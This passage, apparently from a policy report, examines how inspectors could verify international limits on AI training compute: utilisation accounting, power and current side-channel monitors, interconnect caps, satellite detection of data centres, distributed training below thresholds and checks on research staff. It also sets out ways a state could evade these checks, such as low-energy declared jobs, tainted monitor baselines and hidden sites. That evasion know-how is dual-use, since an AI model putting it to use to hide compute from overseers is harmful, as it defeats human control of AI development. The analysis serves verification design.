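10,000 chips × 120 days × 86,400 seconds × 990 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 operations

That total assumes the chips run at full speed. If they turn 40% of their peak speed into useful work, the total is about 4.1 × 10^25. Suppose the operator declares jobs that add up to exactly that amount, most of them running existing models for customers, and re-running samples confirms them. The declared jobs would then account for all the work the chips did, but only if 40% was the right figure.

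| Utilisation the site could really reach | Total operations | Left over after the declared jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.1 × 10^25 | Almost nothing |
| 42% | 4.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

Each percentage point equals about 10^24 operations, the size of a forbidden training run in MIRI's draft. At 45%, the declared jobs would take about 107 days, and the operator could use all 10,000 chips for something else in the remaining 13 days.

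An error of five points is easy to make. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. Inspectors could cautiously assume 50%, but then an honest operator who managed only 40% could account for just 96 of the 120 days. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators reach the higher figure. That would reduce false alarms, but a government may not want to teach its rival to use chips more efficiently.

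An operator can also make declared jobs look bigger than they were by declaring the same job twice or adding operations that the chips never performed. Inspectors would have to look for duplicates and for code that does nothing useful.

The error matters less if the limit is higher. This site could not reach 10^27 operations in 120 days even at full speed, but a government might control many sites. One percentage point of utilisation across 20 million H100-equivalents, about the world's stock at the end of 2025, comes to 2 × 10^27 operations in the same period. If the United States has 72% of that stock, an error of less than one percentage point could conceal a run of 10^27 operations, but only if the country could combine the spare capacity of all its data centres.

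### What power measurements can show

Inspectors would like to measure the work directly instead of guessing the utilisation. This is difficult to do with a power meter because, although every operation uses energy, the amount varies, and the operator controls most of the factors that affect it.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia A100 chips. A 32-bit operation on energy-intensive numbers used about 25 times as much energy as an 8-bit operation on zeros. Among 16-bit operations alone, energy use still varied by a factor of two. A cheating operator can therefore run the declared job in a way that uses little energy, let inspectors assume that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

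In a test, the researchers' cheating run hid work equal to 41% of the chip's full capacity and used no more energy than an honest run would have. They calculate that a power meter combined with a check of the declared number format cannot rule out hidden work of up to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as declared 16-bit work.

The limit on hidden work falls to 5.9% under ideal conditions, where inspectors can re-run the declared job to measure its energy use, know the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles a real AI model. There is not yet a deployable way to check the clock speed independently, and without that check the limit stays near 100%. The tests covered single chips and give no figure for a whole site. If 5.9% did hold for the 10,000-chip site above, the worst case would be about 6 × 10^24 hidden operations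 in 120 days. A bound that tight would be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, but not one of 10^24.

Other researchers use electrical measurements to identify what kind of work chips are doing, rather than how much. This would be enough at a site that is allowed to run finished models but not to train new ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), by Gargiulo and Kulp, describes software that recognised training from a chip's electric current with 97% accuracy, even for types of model that were not in its examples. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when a light form of training was mixed with other work, though a further test for each update of the model raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using readings from the chips themselves, but only 43% against one method of disguising the work.

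Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current while an H200 chip did permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. He therefore did not have to guess in advance how a cheat might disguise forbidden work. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 probes would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so inspectors would probably have to ignore single alarms and look for many at once. The test covered only one chip, a very small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

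The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the data used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Kimpson tested it with ordinary training, but this did not reveal the problem because the monitor still flagged nearly all of it. Inspectors would need to be sure that no other work was running when they made the recording.

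Sensors can reveal secrets too. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip. A host would therefore want inspectors to analyse such recordings only inside the trusted cluster. Daley mentions a method that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this does not show a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

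### Slowing the connections between chips

Inspectors may never be able to measure a site's work precisely, so it would help to make the computing they can't account for less useful. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a group would have fast connections to each other, but the links out of the group would be only fast enough to carry text, and too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. The site could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together.

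At 40% utilisation, a single group of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to perform 10^24 operations, even if it did nothing else. The whole site in the example above needed less than three days. Inspectors would also learn very little about the host's work, because they would check cables and switches and never see any code. Of all these methods, this limit probably comes closest to what Daley asks for.

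It suits a halt better than it suits Plan A, under which large training runs continue. It may also become less effective as developers learn to spread training over distant sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes, as a precaution, that training spread out in this way will soon work almost as well as training in one place.

### When a state makes its own chips

Most of these checks are easier if the operator bought its chips from another company. A company that buys Nvidia's chips cannot change how Nvidia designs them, and Nvidia has little reason to help one customer cheat. Inspectors can also obtain the same model of chip, measure its speed and energy use, and apply the results to the company's site.

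A state with its own chip industry could order the chip designer to build in a way around the security features, keep a copy of the secret keys, or understate the chip's speed. If the 10,000 chips in the example were 10% faster than their official specification, the site would perform 4 × 10^24 more operations than a calculation based on the specification would show.

Inspectors could take chips at random, remove their layers one by one and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so this is slow and expensive. It can show that a chip matches its declared design, but the host would have to disclose that design, and inspectors would still have to search it for hidden functions. Protecting the data centre's secrets this way could mean revealing the chip industry's. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no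 single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Re-running also becomes harder, because the trusted cluster may need the host's own chips to reproduce its results, and those chips could contain the same hidden functions. Inspectors could ask the host to convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips. They could also imitate the host's chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

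The problem affects both leading countries. American inspectors would distrust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have the same reason to distrust Nvidia's and Google's. Chinese inspectors would find it difficult to check even a private American company that bought all its chips, because the US government could enlist the supplier. This is a strong argument for relying on taps, sensors and slow connections, which do not require either side to trust the other's chips.

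### What inspectors could use now

Inspectors could begin with the visits and cameras they would already use to count chips, and add electricity meters. Scher and Thiergart rightly argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, but such access puts more secrets at risk, because a person walking through a data centre sees more than a well-designed sensor records.

The more discreet methods need further work. *Verification for International AI Governance* judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that a few years of serious effort could change this. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The 2026 tests of current and power are an advance, but they used one chip at a time, and the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose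 still needs to be built and tested.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Full deployment is a much bigger task because precise monitoring may need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

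If inspectors cannot establish what a site is doing, the operator can switch the site off. Baker and colleagues list temporary pauses among the possible responses to an ambiguous finding. Inspectors can easily check that a cluster is unplugged, and doing so exposes no secrets. Leaving the chips idle is less convincing, since idle A100s still drew 63 to 96 watts in tests by Kimpson and colleagues.

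At a rental price of $3 an hour, switching off 10,000 H100s would cost about $720,000 a day. Switching off 20 million would cost $1.4 billion a day, besides the harm to everyone who relied on them. Pauses are therefore affordable for a disputed building but not for a whole industry. A state could also demand pauses just to slow its rival, so an agreement would have to limit how often each side could ask for one.

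## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors must know where a data centre is before they can meter it, re-run its jobs or have it switched off. To find undeclared ones, other countries have to look for things that a large data centre can't easily avoid producing, such as heat.

### What a data centre gives away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. A site that draws 100 MW releases about 100 MW of heat day and night, usually through large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) calls this equipment a key reason outsiders can find large data centres.

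The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says analysts look for a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling towers with round fan openings. Most of these are visible when each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, but the small fans on some chillers are visible only when each pixel covers less than 30. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, but would find it harder to identify the buildings in the images.

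*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need the host state's permission from "national technical means", the arms control term for monitoring that another state can do without that permission. States can detect most signs of a data centre without permission, but they need it to obtain some of the most informative records.

| Sign | How another country can read it | Does it need the host's consent? |
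|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant, substation, generators | Satellite photographs | No |
| Heat | Infrared satellites, or aircraft for more detail | Only for aircraft |
| Construction | Satellite photographs taken over months | No |
| Steady power draw | The electricity company's records | Yes, unless spies obtain them |
| Imported equipment | Customs and sales records in supplier countries | No, but the suppliers must help |
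| Payments | Reports from banks abroad | No, if the money crosses a border |

Infrared images can show whether a site is running, which is hard to tell from a photograph of its roof. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Texas that was detailed enough to show cooling systems and substations. But machines that mine bitcoin give off the same heat as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can be used to tell AI data centres from other kinds, and think data centres may sometimes be confused with other industrial buildings. A data centre's temperature tends to stay within a narrow range all day because its chips and cooling never stop, which is a useful clue for identifying one.

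Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because its power use stays steady overnight while an office's falls sharply. Economists have similarly used electricity figures to test whether China exaggerated its economic growth. Steady use only narrows the search, though, because smelters, paper mills and refrigerated warehouses also run around the clock.

Purchases leave a trail because data centres are so expensive. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $440 million for a 10 MW site. Buyers also need specialised components other than chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of these for their records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes monitoring such purchases the way banks monitor payments for money laundering. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report of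 suspicious payments exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized over $100 million. Such monitoring would work well against a company that imports its equipment, but foreign banks and customs officers would have much less to notice if a state made its own chips and paid for them from a secret budget.

### How detection changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre has to be before these signs stop helping to reveal it. The table uses their descriptions for the three smaller sizes. Its costs are rough because they are scaled down from Epoch AI's figure for far bigger sites.

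| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost | Cooling visible from outside | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | $4–9 billion | Very large chiller plant or rows of towers | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $440 million | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Hundreds of data centres, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $44 million | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
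| 100 | 100 kW | $4 million | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been among the largest in the world in mid-2024. It would need 100 MW under Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of one kilowatt per chip. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate 150 to 200 MW after adding network equipment and allowing for denser chips. Few other buildings use that much power, and the closest match in the United States is probably a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Analysts could examine them one by one.

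A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can be as small as 2,000 square metres, but it still needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a row of towers beside such a small building is an anomaly. But the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so 3% of the smaller ones is still more than 150,000. Analysts would have to distinguish a tall array on the ground from the modest rooftop units on some ordinary buildings. If they can, the list of candidates becomes manageable. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably missed some in China and some that companies run for their own use.

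A 1 MW data centre, which holds about 1,000 H100-equivalents, can't be identified by its equipment. It can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3% of American commercial buildings, or roughly 180,000, have central chillers. The data centre's power use doesn't identify it either, since a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse can also draw a steady megawatt.

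A hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioner found on about 2.5 million American commercial buildings, or 43% of them. Aircraft can photograph such a site in more detail than satellites can, but the extra detail would not help identify it because its air conditioner would look ordinary.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore place the threshold for physical searches at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. Detection is good above that size and gets much worse below it. On-site inspections can't make up for this, because there are too many candidate sites. By comparison, New START allowed each side only 18 inspections a year.

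How useful satellites are for finding undeclared data centres depends on the limit. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, so breaking a limit that high would probably require a site large enough for satellites to find. But 100 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about ten months, and most of the clusters that the draft requires owners to declare are too small to recognise from above.

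### The evidence for a 10 MW breaking point

The 10 MW figure comes mainly from one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to identify data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

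Four sites are too few to show at what size detection fails. If the program could find half of all small data centres, it would still miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size at which detection fails could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many larger sites were in the sample or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. False alarms matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. A program that wrongly flagged one commercial building in a thousand would flag 5,900 in the United States, several times the estimated number of large data centres in the world.

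Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and sets no lower limit on what a more determined search could find. Intelligence agencies may already do better with sharper images and secret sources. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that American agencies "develop and operationalize" ways of monitoring AI compute unilaterally, which suggests that their methods are still incomplete.

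Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres is evidence that outsiders can study large sites. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of the world's supply at the time. Its researchers measure chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the site's power. They compare the result with building permits and company statements.

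Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, describes in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* how it found sites even though developers operate for as long as possible under obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Satellite images can also reveal errors in companies' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis with official accounts, and found that published timelines and permits were not reliable on their own.

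However, Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, a rumour or an existing database and then looks for the site, which is much easier than searching a whole country without leads. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres will be too obscure to leave leads, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

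The amount of computing that fits under a detection threshold measured in megawatts will grow each year, because new chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW for its computing equipment, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects that the site will have 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. A 10 MW site with the same mix of chips would go from 8,400 H100-equivalents to 23,000 without becoming any easier to detect. If the Nebraska site keeps its old chips, the new ones alone will provide about 4,500 per megawatt, so a 10 MW site that used only the latest chips could hold 45,000.

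### When a government hides the site

None of these sites' owners tried to deceive satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state trying to do so could hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. They take the number of chips that investigators can't trace as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden site. The Plan A team has modelled secret AI projects in detail, but *Additional research for Plan A* also reports substantial uncertainty and different intuitions among team members.

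A company hiding a large data centre would have to deceive its own government as well as foreign ones. It needs planning permission, a grid connection and often an environmental permit, and officials learn the project's size from each application. Neighbours can object, and journalists can read the files. A state hiding a data centre issues the permits itself and can usually direct the grid operator, so it can keep the permit and grid records secret or never create them. It can also close its airspace to foreign aircraft. Other countries then lose the documents that Epoch AI uses to confirm what it sees, and have only satellites, spies and records kept outside that state.

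A government has an ordinary reason to refuse inspections on military land. Satellites could still detect a new cooling plant there, but foreign analysts would struggle to show that it cooled AI chips rather than, say, a communications centre.

Building a data centre underground hides the building but not the excavation, and its heat must still be released somewhere. Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already use several techniques to detect underground construction. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling machinery can also help, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they must be placed near the site. Inspectors can therefore use them to confirm a suspected site, but not to search a whole country.

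Generating its own power keeps a data centre out of the electricity company's records. The practice may also attract less attention than it once did, because American policy has begun to encourage it. But large generators need fuel and add to the heat a site gives off. A 10 MW site running on diesel would burn roughly 60,000 litres a day, about two road tankers' worth, and a gas plant would need a pipeline.

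Some people worry about data centres on the seabed, which would be very hard to see once they were running. Teague and colleagues consider them an unlikely way to cheat, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians can fix such faults quickly in a building but not in a sealed capsule under water. Teague and colleagues worry more about underground sites and data centres that look like ordinary industrial buildings. These would also need repairs, and therefore regular deliveries and a permanent staff.

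Research on underwater sites has found that their construction is easier to notice than their operation, and the same is probably true underground. This favours a state that builds before an agreement begins, while nobody is looking closely. Analysts can check old satellite images, but only if they have some idea where to look.

An agreement could prohibit concealment itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or use deliberate concealment against them. Under a similar rule, a country that covered a cooling plant would have to explain the cover, and its accusers would not first have to prove what was underneath. The rule would be harder to apply to a data centre inside an ordinary factory, because the roof has an innocent purpose.

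### Training spread over many small sites

A state might spread its chips across sites too small to find. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, a full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second home internet connection would take more than four hours, far too slow to repeat after every step.

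Newer methods need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, sends a compressed summary of what changed, and receives an average of the changes from all sites. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computing, but an ordinary internet connection can be fast enough.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already forbids such distributed training, because it counts chips that work together on one task as a single cluster, however slow the connection between them. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this ban would be hard to enforce. Each site could avoid registration by staying below 16 H100-equivalents, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

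The full report appeared in May as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to larger runs. It assumes that no site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and that the violator can wait up to two years. The last column gives the size of the normal run, with all the chips in one place, that would produce an equally good model.

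| Operations in the run | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | About 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | About 6 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | About 2 × 10^25 |

The first row is the most reliable, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. 10^24 is only about twice that, whereas 10^26 is about 200 times that. Rahman also based the estimates of wasted computing on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and warns that the figures become very uncertain above 10^26. Some assumptions, such as an unlimited supply of good training data, favour the violator. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that a state could break a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 without any building that a satellite would notice. At 10^26 the method is expensive and the resulting model is much worse than the number of operations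 suggests.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to the definition, so owners must now also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so a site could stay under the original limit and still hold a large model. With less memory, a violator has to train a smaller model or split a model between sites, and both waste computing power.

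According to MIRI's summary, the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The full report gives the same figure for sites, but puts the rise in cost at only about 50% for a run of 10^25 operations. A state that wanted the model badly would pay 50% more. The extra sites matter more, because each one needs equipment, electricity and someone to maintain it.

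The new limit would not affect the cheapest arrangements that Rahman found for 10^24 and 10^26 operations, the two ends of the range, because they already stay within 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI also argues that a violator would need tens of thousands of sites and could not keep all of them secret. That may be true of the very largest runs, but in the simulation two sites are enough to break MIRI's own ban. Even five times the 34 sites needed for 10^25 operations is only 170, which a government could probably manage with a few hundred trusted people.

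Rahman rated several ways of catching distributed training, separately for states and for everyone else. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) | Medium | Medium |
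| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Internet monitoring works poorly because the sites would send encrypted data, and no more of it than many households do. Rahman advises against capping internet speeds, since the cap would have to apply to the general public. Inspectors would need to visit many sites at once, because the newest training methods can continue after losing some of them. But one discovered site might contain evidence that leads to the others.

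*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman's results suggest that this has already happened for runs at the lowest proposed limits. Enforcing those limits depends much more on knowing where the chips went than on finding the buildings. A distributed run needs more chips than a normal one, which makes a good chip register harder to evade.

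## Checking research and the people who do it

A hidden cluster becomes more useful every year even if nobody adds a chip to it, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster that would take 27 months to train a certain model today could train an equally good one in a month three years from now. If an agreement limited chips but let research continue, inspectors would therefore have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

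### How much compute new ideas need

Chip limits would slow research by themselves if inventing better algorithms took huge clusters. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether it does, using 36 pretraining innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Barnett, who works at MIRI, used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

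About two-thirds of the innovations needed no more computing speed than 16 H100s provide, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored. About two-thirds also took fewer than 10^22 operations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The hardware figure is weaker than it looks because it covers only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 15 of those 23 fall within the limit. Barnett has no hardware figure for the other 13, and 12 of them date from 2022 or later, when experiments were getting bigger. The figures for operations cover all 36, and sorting them by date shows how much has changed.

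| Published | Innovations | Took more than 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 1 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 7 |

If the trend continues to 2028, Barnett expects developing a typical innovation to take about 1,000 H100s and, unless the experiments need very little computing, 10^24 operations. A strict cap might then slow research considerably. The estimates leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

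But Barnett measured what researchers used, which can be more than they needed. They had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

A violator would still have to find out which ideas work in large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail at scale. Chip limits therefore probably slow research, but a state with a few thousand hidden chips could continue it.

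### What a research ban would cover and how to check it

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international office would decide which restricted research is banned and which scientists may do under monitoring. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

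Scher lists 28 ways to check such a ban. Eight are meant to find secret projects, twelve to monitor organisations that have declared themselves (such as former AI developers), five to monitor declared chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The table covers the main ones, except those that rely on people disclosing information. The costs in its last column are rough judgements, because Scher discusses them mostly in general terms.

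| Check | Aimed at | How it works | Cost to privacy and free inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Declared organisations | An AI system reads all their code and flags forbidden methods | Moderate, if it reports only violations |
| Monitored devices and secured rooms | Their staff | Inspectors oversee software on work computers, and staff leave personal devices outside | High |
| Advance review of plans and papers | Scientists in neighbouring fields | Inspectors read proposals before work starts and results before publication | High, because officials decide what scientists may study |
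| Review of training methods | Declared data centres | Inspectors compare the code for a training run with known methods | Moderate |
| Monitoring of AI use | Declared data centres | Software reads requests and answers for signs of forbidden research | High, because it covers every user |
| List of approved models | Declared chips | Chips run only models that cannot do forbidden research | Moderate |
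| International search warrants | Suspected secret projects | Inspectors search buildings, files and computers | High, but for few people |
| Sting operations | People willing to join or supply a secret project | Agents pose as recruiters or chip buyers | High, with a risk of entrapment |
| Signed statements | Declared organisations | Five or more employees from different divisions state that no forbidden work is under way | Low |

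Scher rates the automated checks highest for declared organisations, because a person needs to look only when the software finds something. Inspectors would have to confirm that the software reviewed every piece of code and that nobody had tricked it.

The review of training methods could catch a project that developed a new method on hidden chips and then needed a large monitored cluster to use it, because an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. The review would miss a state that had enough hidden chips to develop and use such a method in secret.

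Most of these checks work better on companies than on secret government laboratories. A company that sells AI services can hardly avoid declaring itself, but a secret laboratory stays undeclared, so its staff never install the monitoring software. Inspectors might search it under a warrant, which Scher suggests having an international judge approve, but the host country's police could still keep them out. Under the draft treaty, short-notice inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

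### Whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help the most in finding secret projects. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries. At least 27 were insiders, and at least 26 acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Four received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies.

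The sample is small, and it favours successful cases because Beri and Baker drew it from lists of well-known ones. It leaves out everyone who kept quiet or wasn't believed. The cases also suggest that whistleblowers may act too late. Among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was about three years, whereas a forbidden training run might take months.

Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. California's AI law caps fines at $1 million, so the same share would be at most $300,000, which is little compensation for losing a career at a leading AI company. A state that breaks a treaty may pay no fine, so the other members would have to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues note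 that this could look like paying people to betray their country.

Whistleblowers are harder to protect from a government than from an employer. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against them and their families, cancel secrecy agreements that prevent reporting, and offer asylum and safe passage. Asylum has precedents, such as a 1949 American law that lets the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families. But people have to leave their country before they can claim asylum, and Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme only on his first trip abroad. A government can refuse to let key researchers travel, or let them go only if their children stay at home.

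Baker and colleagues propose a way to hear from people who cannot leave. The state would regularly send all relevant employees to a nearby office controlled by foreign inspectors. All visits would last the same time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Employees could also read their employer's declarations on a screen hidden from both sides' officials and say whether the declarations were accurate. The method would work well at a declared company, but a state could choose not to send the members of a secret project. Inspectors might still notice if a well-known researcher never came.

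Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone inside their own organisation. That may solve the problem in a company, but in a secret state project it would warn the people hiding the work.

### Interviews, resident auditors and intelligence

Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to reveal it, because a group may struggle to keep a lie consistent. Inspectors could protect other secrets by asking only about agreed subjects. The draft treaty would allow a researcher's own government to oversee the interview and prevent misconduct. That makes sense if the suspect is the researcher's employer, but if it is the government itself, its official in the room can intimidate the witness.

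Scher also lists polygraphs but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

Resident auditors would work full-time inside organisations that used to develop AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a good precedent, having kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor could learn what normal work looks like and ask why a team had suddenly changed projects. A company would find it hard to run a large second project without the auditor noticing, but a government could move the researchers to a military site. An auditor from a rival country might also be a spy, so the host would have some reason to restrict access.

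Auditors could at least notice which researchers had left. The draft treaty would monitor where people with experience in restricted research are employed, and it cites a programme begun in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Under a ban on AI research, a similar lack of publications would be weaker evidence of a secret project, since law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too.

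Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, all without the suspected state's permission. However, Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than weapons programmes because it needs few chips and little else that is visible. States are also harder to spy on than companies, which have few defences against a foreign spy service. A state can vet recruits, watch them and divide the work so that few people understand its purpose.

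### How many people matter

These methods are more practical if only a few people can advance frontier AI. Estimates of their number vary enormously, and some are little more than guesses.

| Group | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier models | Hundreds | A common belief in the industry |
| Listed contributors to one model | 287 (GPT-4) to 1,254 (Gemini) | Names in published papers |
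| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names from six models, rounded up for companies that publish no list |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate |
| Staff of relevant chip companies | About 1 million | Company totals, including many people with no special knowledge |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Inferred from users of AI websites and courses |

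In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous amount of compute to develop a frontier model. This is the lowest figure and has the weakest support, because it is one manager's opinion of talent rather than a count of the people who could do the work. A researcher at MIRI guesses that without the top 500 people, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the total number of people relevant to frontier AI.

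Inspectors could interview 500 people every few months, but interviewing 70,000 would take a large agency, and most of those people would have nothing to hide. Some specialists would be easier to cover because there are fewer of them. A state that wanted to tamper with the monitoring equipment inside chips would probably need experts in hardware security, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them.

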